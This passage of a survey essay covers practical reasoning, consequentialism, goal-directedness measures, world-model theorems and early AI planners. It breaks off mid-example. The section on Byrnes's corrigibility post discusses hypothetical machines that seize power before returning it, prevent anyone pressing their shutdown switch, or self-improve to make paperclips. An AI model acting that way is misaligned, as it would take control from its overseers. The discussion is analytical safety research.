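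Suppose a woman wants to give her father a fitting funeral. She can't forecast which arrangements would achieve that until she has some idea of what would make a funeral fitting for him. He sang in a church choir for thirty years, but he had stopped believing. Once she has settled on a short gathering at his sailing club with two of the old hymns, she can plan it by phone in an afternoon. She did most of her thinking earlier, when she was working out what would be fitting rather than how to bring it about.

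Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, calls this kind of thinking specifying an end and treats it as a form of reasoning in its own right. He asks how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, since her other ends, some of which may conflict, affect how she should specify it. The daughter also wants to comfort her mother, who still believes, and that is a reason for the hymns. Richardson extends the account to ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake.

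The daughter's thinking was partly planning, because picturing the sailing club may well have helped her see that it suited him. A defender of the four-part process could say that it was all planning, and that she pictured several funerals and picked the one she liked best. But she couldn't rank the funerals by how fitting they were until she had a standard, and she was deliberating in order to find one. So deliberation about ends adds a way of building the ranking to the four-part process. It contradicts only the stronger claim that all practical thinking consists of forecasting, searching and applying an existing ranking.

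It also challenges Hume, because if the daughter can specify her end well or badly, reason seems to do more than discover causes. A follower of Hume would answer that her other desires, such as her wish to comfort her mother, settled how she specified it, and that she used reason only to work out which funeral would satisfy most of them. Refuting that answer would require a case in which two specifications satisfy her other desires equally well and one is still more reasonable.

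### Plans made earlier

The traveller to Oxford arranged her meeting last week. When a friend in another city invites her to lunch this morning, she declines without working out how much she would enjoy it. The American philosopher Michael Bratman has built a theory of human agency on cases like this. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) argues that people make partial plans in advance, which give them problems to solve, such as how to get to Oxford, and rule out some options before they are compared. This suits creatures with limited time and attention. Bratman uses "planning agent" for someone who commits herself ahead of time in this way, so a chess program that starts its search afresh at every move is a planner but not a planning agent in his sense.

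Filtering fits easily into the four-part process, since any practical search leaves out most options. A chess player, for example, habitually drops moves that look unpromising. The traveller's filter differs only in that it excludes the lunch even though the lunch might have turned out very well.

Bratman's requirement of stability is harder to fit into a consequentialist account. He lists it among the norms of rational planning, along with consistency and means-end coherence, and defends a modest bias towards keeping one's existing plans. Suppose the traveller does think about the lunch and judges that it would be slightly better than the meeting. If she goes to Oxford anyway because that was the plan, she is not choosing her action by her latest forecast.

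One reply is that she chose a policy. People who reopen every decision get little done, so someone comparing policies by their results might well choose to stick to her plans. She would then be using outcomes to choose the policy, and the policy would settle what she does now. Bratman accepts that being the kind of agent who makes plans has practical benefits, but he doesn't think they fully explain why she should keep to this plan on this occasion. A reason to have a disposition is not automatically a reason to act on it every time. He therefore adds that keeping to one's plans is part of governing one's own life. If this moves the traveller, she may simply want to be someone who governs her own life, and keeping the plan is part of what she wants. Whether she chose by outcome then depends on whether keeping the plan can be part of an outcome.

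### What a single step is worth

In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White asks whether intending an end gives someone any reason to take the means. The paper begins with a man who decides, for no good reason, to turn the square tiles in his bathroom through 90 degrees, which will leave the floor looking exactly the same. If intending an end gave him reasons to take the means, he would have a reason for each step, from tearing up the tiles to turning them and sticking them down again. Together those steps make up the whole job, so merely deciding to do a pointless job would have given him a reason to do it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most of White's argument is an attempt to avoid it.

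The obvious way to avoid it is to say that reasons for means come from the value of the end, whatever the person intends. A parent has a reason to enrol her child in school because the child should get an education, even if she doesn't intend to provide one. White's second case is a counterexample. He has a free afternoon and could visit his friend Gilly, who lives across the river to the north, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Either would be a good way to spend the time. He must cross the river to see Gilly, but if he is going to the exhibition, he has no reason at all to cross it.

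John Brunero and Niko Kolodny have proposed that the intention matters as evidence. Crossing the river has value if it will probably help bring about the visit, and intending to visit Gilly makes that more probable. White objects that this lets a poor choice justify itself. Suppose the visit has a utility of 10 and the exhibition 6, but he has decided on the exhibition. Because he treats his later steps as facts to be predicted, he expects that if he walked north he would turn back before he got to Gilly's house. Walking north then has an expected utility of 0 and walking south has 6, so he keeps choosing the exhibition, even though the visit would be better.

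He avoids the mistake if he compares whole plans, because the visit then wins by 10 to 6. White's own solution is broadly similar. He suggests that instrumental reasons support crossing the river in order to see Gilly, rather than crossing it as such.

But comparing whole plans can mislead too. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to write the review, but if he accepts, he almost certainly won't write it. Suppose a review from him is worth 10, declining is worth 4 because someone else will then write one, and accepting but writing nothing is worth 0. The plan "accept and write" beats declining. If he gives himself a 10 per cent chance of writing the review, though, the expected value of accepting is only 1, so he should decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter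 disagrees that he should decline, because if the professor ought to write the review, which involves accepting, and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do.

The two cases seem to differ in how much control each person has over his later acts. The man on his way to the exhibition can change his mind simply by thinking again, whereas the professor has good evidence that his resolutions don't last. So a planner has to distinguish the future acts it can settle now from those it can only predict, and the four-part process doesn't include a way to do this. White asks which steps are justified, and he doesn't deny that people forecast and compare. But his cases do show that "action" is ambiguous in the description of the process, since a step can be worth taking as part of a plan but not by itself.

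### Deciding as predicting

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, goes much further than Brunero and Kolodny by proposing that practical reasoning consists entirely of prediction. On his view, someone who decides what to do is predicting what she will do, and her intention is a belief about her own future action. For example, a woman predicts at noon that she will eat a burrito. She then asks what would most likely cause that, and infers that she will walk to the food truck, buy one and bite into it. The inference continues unconsciously until it reaches a prediction about how her muscles are about to contract, and this prediction makes them contract. This is backward chaining, except that she treats the end as a fact to explain.

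People also predict many things that they don't intend. If a scientist is about to stimulate a man's arm, the man can predict that his muscles will contract, but he isn't moving his arm on purpose. At a party, a guest tells a risqué joke to amuse the company and knows that her prudish host will take offence. She intends to tell the joke but only foresees the offence. Ratoff deals with such cases by adopting Gilbert Harman and David Velleman's idea that an intention is a special kind of prediction, with a content something like "I will do this because of this very prediction". The man's prediction is not of this kind, because he believes that the scientist will move his arm. Neither is the guest's, because she doesn't think that expecting to offend the host will make her offend him.

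This account keeps the forecast and the search but has no separate ranking step, because Ratoff holds that desires are beliefs too. The woman has a lifetime of evidence about which outcomes she brings about for their own sake, such as her own wellbeing, and she predicts from it that she will bring about more of them. Suppose she hears that the food truck has been making people ill. She knows that she avoids illness, so she stops predicting that she will eat there, and she stays away. Someone with ordinary desires would change course just as quickly, so researchers could not use outcome devaluation to tell the two apart. Ratoff's theory explains what the ranking consists of, and if he is right, the four-part process still takes place.

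The theory is attractive because it explains behaviour with only one kind of mental state and one set of norms. It also fits a theory in neuroscience, associated with Karl Friston, that all the brain does is reduce the errors in its predictions. But it has trouble with people who are trying to change. A man who has drunk for pleasure every evening for ten years has excellent evidence that he will do the same tonight. If he resolves not to, he seems to be deciding against the evidence. Ratoff could point to other evidence, such as the times when the man looked after himself. It is less clear what Ratoff could say about someone who has hardly ever looked after himself and resolves to start.

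### Acts done for their own sake

At the beginning of the *Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes ends that are products, such as a ship, from ends that are activities. He later says that making always has an end beyond itself, while good action is its own end. This looks inconsistent with his remark, in the passage on deliberation, that actions are for the sake of other things. One way to reconcile the two claims is to say that a step in a plan is done for the sake of something else, but the whole action need not be.

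The philosopher Candace Vogler's view of reasons fits this reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she holds that when someone has a reason to do something, at least one of her reasons is nearly always that doing it leads towards completing a larger action or forms part of it. Someone making a salad has a reason to chop nuts, but if she goes on chopping obsessively after the salad is finished, the chopping has become irrational. This is true whatever her reason for wanting the salad. Similarly, a man who sings purely for the love of singing turns the page to reach the next verse.

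So people can plan how to do something they do for its own sake. The man who returned a borrowed book still had to find it and look up the owner's address. But he chose to return it because he had said he would, not by comparing the outcomes of returning it and keeping it. The four-part process is absent from that one choice, unless "he kept his word" counts as an outcome.

### What counts as an outcome

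If it does count, the man chose by outcome after all, and so did the singer and the traveller who sticks to her plan.

Moral philosophers "consequentialize" a rival theory by taking whatever it says makes an act wrong and counting that as something bad in the outcome. Many people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to stop two other killings. This seems hard to explain by judging acts by their outcomes, since two killings seem worse than one. James Dreier suggested letting the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing, so that an outcome in which she herself kills someone can rank lower for her than one in which other people kill two. Douglas Portmore has defended a moral theory of this kind. Campbell Brown's "Consequentialize This" argues that the method has limits. Some theories hold that a person can face a choice in which every option is wrong, and no ranking can reproduce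 that verdict if the best available option is always permissible.

Dreier, Portmore and Brown were asking which acts are right. The redescription has even fewer limits when it is used to describe minds, because a formal proof shows that any policy maximises some utility function over complete histories. On that description, the woman who turned into her old street by mistake did so because she preferred histories in which she turned there. If "consequentialist" applies to her as well as to the traveller, calling someone a consequentialist gives no information about how they think or what they will do next.

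### The world afterwards or the whole history

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a narrower use of "consequentialist" in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), reserving it for preferences about the future state of the world. Someone with only these preferences chooses between two courses of action by comparing how the world will be after each has ended, typically long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action.

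Byrnes illustrates the difference with Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer. She pays a cent to swap her onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for a mushroom one, and another to go back to pineapple, and she keeps swapping in this way. If she cares only about which pizza she ends up eating, she is wasting her money. But Byrnes points out that she may not care about pizza at all. She might, for example, enjoy making the waiter run to and from the kitchen, in which case she is paying a little for entertainment. An observer can call her behaviour self-defeating only by assuming that her preferences are about which pizza she ends up with.

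His more ordinary example is going to a football game. A fan's idea of going includes what he does now, what will happen during the match, what sort of occasion it is and how things will be afterwards. Suppose the fan could skip the game and take a pill that would leave him with the same memories, mood and sore throat on Monday. If he refused the pill, a ranking of how the world might be on Monday could not explain why.

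Byrnes drew the distinction to describe a machine that lets people switch it off. He thinks that "the humans will remain in control" can't be turned into a ranking of future states. A machine whose only goal was for humans to end up in control might seize power now and give it back much later. He sketches a paperclip maximiser that rates each plan on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. This machine still chooses by forecasting, ranking and searching, but its preferences are not only about future states. He thinks people also have both kinds of preference. He expects powerful machines to act on preferences about the distant future, but argues that they could have other kinds too.

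Some readers thought he used the word too narrowly. In a comment under the post, one argued that preferences about whole histories still concern consequences in the physical world, and are if anything the purest form of consequentialism. In later discussions, other commenters said Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky. On their reading, Yudkowsky's planner prefers some whole worlds to others, and a world includes what happens along the way. They also think his claim is about how the system reasons, so it has to search for actions that lead to worlds it prefers, not just behave in a way that fits some utility function.

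Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky calls some behaviour visibly self-defeating, a description that makes no sense if the agent may have preferences about anything at all. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky usually makes clear what the agent wants before he draws the conclusion. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man named Robert cares only about how many lives are saved. Byrnes later softened his claim about what Yudkowsky expects, but was not persuaded that he had misread Yudkowsky.

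The readings classify familiar cases differently:

| Is this person's choice consequentialist? | Preferences about the world afterwards | Preferences about whole worlds, and a real search | Any behaviour that fits a ranking of histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to the airport to get to Oxford | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He compares ways to spend Saturday and picks the match, for the afternoon itself | No | Yes | Yes |
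| He returns a book because he promised, without comparing anything | No | No | Yes |
| She turns into her old street out of habit | No | No | Yes |

Byrnes argues that people are not pure consequentialists, because they care about things other than outcomes, such as football matches and promises. Still, calling an agent a consequentialist helps predict its behavior. A capable agent that cares only about which pizza it ends up with will not keep paying for swaps that return it to the pizza it started with, and one that cares only about the eventual number of paperclips has an obvious motive to improve itself.

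The commenters count people, including football fans, as consequentialists whenever they forecast and compare outcomes. This is a substantial claim about the mind, and it could be false of any particular choice. But it predicts little until we know what the person cares about. For example, a machine that wanted its present, unaltered self to make as many paperclips as possible would refuse to improve itself, but it would be just as much a planner as the usual paperclip maximiser.

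The commenter who defended preferences about histories thought that even these leave out preferences about what would have happened. For example, a woman who wants to be able to switch off a machine cares about what would happen if she pressed the switch. If she never presses it, the actual course of events may be the same whether or not the switch works. A machine that merely preferred histories in which it shuts down whenever someone presses the switch could satisfy that preference by preventing anyone from pressing it. The commenter would not call a preference about what would have happened consequentialist, but a planner could still act on one by forecasting, for each plan, what the switch would do if someone pressed it.

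Arbital's definition fits the commenters' view better, since it describes forecasting, ranking and acting without limiting what the ranking may be about. Yudkowsky's favourite examples fit Byrnes's view, because being in Oxford and having more paperclips are both results that come after the action. It seems best to use "consequentialist" for the process and to say separately what a given planner cares about, since evidence of one is not evidence of the other. If psychologists find that people shrink from a harmful-looking act even when they know it will hurt nobody, this shows that something besides the later harm affects the choice. The psychologists still have to find out whether those people compared two forecasts and disliked one, or recoiled without making any forecast.

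## What theorems and formal measures can infer from behaviour

### Every policy maximises something

Every policy maximises some utility function over complete histories. An observer who can't look inside a system therefore can't show that it plans by showing that its choices maximise expected utility, unless she limits what the utility can depend on. This is true even if she can watch what the system does in any situation she chooses.

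Any policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function over histories, where a history is a full step-by-step record of what the system saw and did. If the policy picks one action in each situation, the function can assign 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy picks, and 0 to all the others. A system that follows the policy is then certain to produce a history worth 1, however the world responds, and no policy can average more than 1. This applies even to a program that only prints the digits of pi. If a system acts at random, a utility function that assigns every history the same number works, because no other policy could do better.

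In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* to challenge a line of reasoning about advanced AI. Coherence arguments hold that an agent that departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. People reasoned that a very capable agent would avoid such strategies and so maximise expected utility, and they concluded that it would steer the world towards some goal. Shah rejected the last step. If all behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour isn't aimed at anything, then maximising a utility function doesn't imply having an aim.

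A record of a single run doesn't reveal how an agent chooses. As AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the agent could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above every other. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that coherence arguments still imply some pressure towards pursuing goals. Even if she is right, a pressure on how agents develop doesn't show how a particular agent chooses now. To infer that, an observer needs a further premise about what the agent cares about, such as evidence that its makers trained it on results.

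### Letting only consequences count

The proof works because the utility function may depend on the actions themselves. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond examined what follows if only consequences may matter. He used decision trees, which branch wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes, and end in consequences. He placed two main conditions on an agent's behaviour across all finite trees. When she reaches a later part of a tree, she must choose as she would if that part were the whole tree. And if two trees offer the same lotteries over consequences, her choices must lead to the same lotteries in both, however the branches are arranged. Hammond proved that such an agent has a complete and transitive preference ordering over lotteries that satisfies independence. With a continuity condition added, she maximises expected utility.

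People who choose as Allais described fail this test. Suppose a woman first faces a 66 per cent chance of getting nothing. Otherwise, she chooses between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. She takes the certain $24,000, which gives her a 34 per cent chance of $24,000 overall. In a second decision tree, she chooses at the start between a 34 per cent chance of $24,000 and a 33 per cent chance of $27,000, and she takes the chance of $27,000. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, but she ends up with a different one in each. She could avoid this by resolving at the start of the first tree to gamble and sticking to it, but then she would break Hammond's first condition.

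So an observer can show that someone's choices violate Hammond's conditions, provided the observer decides in advance what counts as a consequence. If the woman would feel worse about losing after turning down a guaranteed $24,000, and the observer counts that feeling as a consequence, the two trees no longer offer the same consequences and her choices no longer conflict. If every detail of the history counts, including the actions, the test excludes almost nothing. Like the expected-utility rule, Hammond's conditions concern only what the agent picks, so they can't be used to tell whether the agent made a forecast.

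### What a reward can express

In reinforcement learning, designers usually give the agent a reward at each step and train it to maximise the total, often giving later rewards less weight. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising such a total on average. The usual kind of reward, called Markov, depends only on the current state of the world, the action and perhaps the next state.

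In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice wants to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that, in some environments, no Markov reward can express.

One of the paper's examples has two states and two actions. A robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and in each room it can sweep or wait. Its owner is equally happy with any policy that sweeps at least one of the rooms. If a reward makes "sweep both" and "sweep only the kitchen" equally good, then sweeping the hall must be worth the same as waiting there. If it also makes "sweep both" and "sweep only the hall" equally good, then sweeping the kitchen must be worth the same as waiting there. But then waiting in both rooms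 is just as good as the other policies, and the owner wanted to exclude it. Rewarding every sweep would put the three acceptable policies above the bad one, but the robot would then prefer to sweep both rooms.

The owner's wish can be expressed by a reward that depends on the robot's past actions, given after each round in which it swept at least once. The wish is therefore simple enough to plan for, even though no Markov reward expresses it. An observer limited to Markov rewards can still explain a single policy trivially. If the robot's choice depends only on which room it is in, a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action its policy picks there makes that policy the best. To rule out this explanation, the observer also has to exclude rewards that depend on the robot's actions.

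Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when Markov rewards are enough. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories. If those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some reward always expresses them, as long as it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is simply the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a number γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

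u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is the rest of the history and u is utility.

A woman who likes variety breaks the fifth axiom if she prefers pie for dinner after soup at lunch, and soup after pie. The axiom allows lunch to shrink the gap in value between the two dinners, but not to change which one is better. She may still plan a week of menus very well. If the record of each step included her previous meal, a Markov reward could take it into account, so whether she satisfies the axiom depends partly on how the observer describes her situation.

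Temporal logic also has gaps as a way of stating goals. It expresses a goal as a statement about what happens and when, such as "eventually reach the kitchen", which is either true or false of each history. In a world without chance, a policy that doesn't act at random therefore either succeeds or fails. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that no goal in the language can therefore rank three such policies from best to worst without ties.

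### Why a goal is more than a behaviour

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a set of behaviours, because such a goal already specifies what to do and so leaves the agent little need for intelligence. They prefer to state goals as preferences between histories, without referring to any particular environment, so that the agent has to work out which histories it can bring about.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, illustrate the difference with a rat. On one occasion the rat wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and on another it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best path. If the rat averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals instead, it can look for a path that collects all three cheeses. So knowing the best behaviour for each goal is not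 enough to produce the best behaviour for both.

An agent with a goal can also use new knowledge to change its plans. In another of Abel and Ho's examples, a runner wants to complete the Boston marathon without getting injured. If she learns that regular stretching helps prevent injuries, she adds it to her training. Someone who only follows a finished training schedule has no reason to change it, because the schedule doesn't include the purpose of the runs.

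An observer can intervene by giving a system a new fact, or by combining two goals she has seen it pursue separately, and then check whether it acts well the first time. Outcome devaluation is a test of this kind. The combination has to be new to the system, which might otherwise have already stored a suitable behaviour for it.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure of how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random.

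In the simplest case, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and moves one way or the other. An observer predicts its move by assuming it wants the cheese. A single mistake would refute a prediction of perfect choices, so she uses a family of predictions, one for each level of success. Each is as random as possible for a mouse with that level of success. For a single choice, this makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(β × its expected utility). When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and when β is large, it almost always takes the better action. The observer uses whichever β predicts best. The score is the average logarithm of the probability she gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a blind guess.

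Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, and the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction, with β = 0.69, gives that move a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A blind guess gives each move a probability of one half, and ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0.

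These scores measure evidence. A score of 0.69, which is ln 2, means that each move towards the cheese is twice as likely from a mouse that always goes for cheese as from one that moves at random, so ten such moves in a row are 1,024 times as likely. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves to compensate. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign to distinguish avoiding from seeking.

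They also tried the measure on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal square near a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. The more often the agent acted at random, the lower it scored. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the actual goal fell as the goal grew, because more policies would have reached it and success was therefore weaker evidence of an aim.

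The measure avoids the problem raised by the proof about histories because the observer chooses what the utility may depend on, and she can leave out the mouse's own moves. If she includes them, any policy that doesn't act at random can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as another way to avoid the problem.

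Even the maximum score of 0.69 doesn't show that the mouse plans, because a mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex would get the same score. The measure can distinguish either mouse from one that wanders about.

### Objections to the score

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, attack the measure by changing the example, first by removing the cheese. Every move is then equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one that wanders. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. A better defence is that the score measures evidence of a goal. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so 0 is the right score even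 if it does.

Next they replace the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so it does as well as it can. They concede that this case doesn't itself challenge the measure, because the stone has only one option and the maximum score with one option is ln 1 = 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard then return to the mouse example, replacing the cheese with a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it moves. They argue that whether the mouse affects the utility depends on how the observer sets up the model. They are right, but the score is easy to work out for each setup. If the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, both moves have the same utility and the score is 0. If it also depends on the route, a mouse that always goes left can get the maximum score for wanting to take that route.

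The examples of the stone and the black hole leave open how to separate what a system wants from what it can do. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that might help. It measures an agent's abilities in controlled tests, calculates the best result the agent could achieve with them, and compares that with its actual behaviour. This would distinguish an agent that could do well but doesn't try from one that can't do well.

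A harder objection is that the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal, some more detailed than others. The mouse may want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The observer can test some of these by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) limit the detail by treating two experiences as equivalent if the goal gives no reason to prefer either. For someone who only wants to get to the park, all routes there are equivalent, but if she also wants coffee, the routes that pass her favourite café form a separate group. This defines which details matter, but the observer still has to discover them, and no finite number of tests will rule out every more detailed description.

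MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later result only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the later result. Suppose a mouse wants to be well fed and can achieve this only by getting the cheese. It scores at least as high for wanting the cheese as for wanting to be well fed, so an observer can't tell from these scores which of the two it wants for its own sake. To find out, she has to break the connection, for example by making the cheese useless as food.

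Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide simultaneously. Each decision now depends on the other, so the diagram of causes contains a loop, and the measure only works on diagrams without loops. If the mice are competing, one might move away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other would have to work out what the first expects it to believe. Game theory has methods for such cases, but these require extra assumptions about what the mice know and whether they cooperate, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

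An observer can remove the loop by letting each mouse see only the other's previous move, or by treating the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. The second method works only as long as the second mouse doesn't change its policy in response. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. The score does depend on the model, but two observers who agree on the variables will calculate the same score. If they disagree, they can test whose variables better predict the result of the next experiment.

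### Recovering a world model from choices

Other theorems concern the forecast. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator doesn't act at random. A regulator could meet that condition by taking the same action in every state. They prove a stronger result about agents that are competent at many goals.

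In this set-up, the world has finitely many states, and the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities that connect actions to results never change. The agent sees the full state of the world and doesn't act at random. The observer gives it goals made up of subgoals to achieve in order. Each subgoal must be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and telling her it's broken. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

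An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has consistent preferences, and it applies regardless of the agent's design or training.

The observer recovers the agent's world model by offering it bets. Suppose a robot has to deal with a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and the observer wants to infer that figure. She gives the robot a goal that it can pursue by pressing one of two buttons. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times in the next ten pushes, and if it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result. When r is 6, the chance of at most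 six openings is 0.35, so it presses green. When r is 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it presses red. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. She can narrow the range by using more pushes, and repeat the procedure for every state and action.

A robot that sometimes fails might switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. If p is the true probability of a result, Richens and colleagues prove that

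error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most 0.079 at depth 101 and 0.040 at depth 401. An agent that fails most of the time must still have an accurate model if it keeps to its failure rate on deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.005, which is larger than p, so the agent may not know that the event can happen.

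Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such an agent's policy to set any useful limit on the probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, a robot that has one push to get through either of two doors can always choose the better door without knowing whether it opens on 20 or 90 per cent of pushes.

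*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world and to agents that sometimes act at random. The random agents must have a failure rate below one half. In the bets, a robot that chooses its button by tossing a fair coin, and then does everything else perfectly, always has at least half the best possible chance of success. It therefore meets the standard for a failure rate of one half, but its choices carry no information about the door. Below one half, the robot has to favour the better button whenever the two chances are far enough apart. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

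### Why a model is not a search

The observer can find the world model only because she knows which goals the agent is pursuing. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem, which derives the world model from the policy and the goals, with two related problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. An observer who knows only the policy has neither the goals nor the world model. If she sees a commuter take the bus, she can't tell whether he expects rain and hates getting wet or expects a dry day and likes buses.

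A version of the theorem also covers agents with false beliefs. If an agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model. A robot that wrongly believes the door opens half the time would switch buttons between 4 and 5.

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose an engineer works out the right button for every bet about the sticky door and gives the robot a list. The observer would recover the same 70 per cent from this robot as from one that calculates the chances. But the robot with the list makes no forecasts and compares no outcomes. The engineer did both beforehand, and the observer worked out the percentage from the robot's choices.

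No robot could store a list of answers for every possible goal. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent that is competent at all of them must work out its answers from something much smaller. This makes it more plausible that the agent searches, but doesn't prove it, because a short rule can also replace a long list. For example, "Press red if r is at least 70 per cent of the number of pushes" works for all, or very nearly all, lengths of bet about this door.

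The observer could distinguish the robots by oiling the door, telling them it now opens on 90 per cent of pushes, and seeing which ones change their bets at once. The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover this test.

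## Machines built to choose by predicted outcomes

An engineer who builds forecasting and search into a program can tell that it plans by reading the code, rather than inferring it from the program's choices. She can also remove one part and see what changes. Programmers have built programs that plan since the 1950s. Others have built machines that act well without planning, partly to show that planning matters less than people had assumed.

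### Goals and subgoals

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and searches for an operator, an action whose effects it has on record, that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator can't be applied yet, the program sets a subgoal of reaching a situation where it can, and repeats the process for that subgoal. In Newell and Simon's everyday example, a father has to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces, but his car needs a new battery. A garage could fit one, so he has to let the garage know, which he can do by telephone.

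The method was general because it was separate from the facts about any particular problem. Users supplied the operators and a table of which differences each one reduced, and the same program could then prove theorems in logic or solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The method works poorly when the solution begins with a step away from the goal, such as driving away from the school to reach the only bridge.

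The Stanford Research Institute adapted the idea for a robot that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described the design before the program was finished. The program's world model is a set of statements in logic, such as "box B is at b". Each operator has preconditions that must be true before the robot can use it, a delete list of statements that stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. To push a box from x to y, the robot and the box must both be at x. The program deletes the statements that they are at x and adds statements that they are at y.

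Anything not on the lists stays the same. This convention deals with the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change. An earlier planner by Cordell Green needed extra axioms for this, including the rule that objects stay put when the robot moves. After each imagined trip, the planner might have to prove that a box was still in the same place.

Nilsson and Fikes work through a small problem by hand. The robot is at a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The reasoning goes like this:

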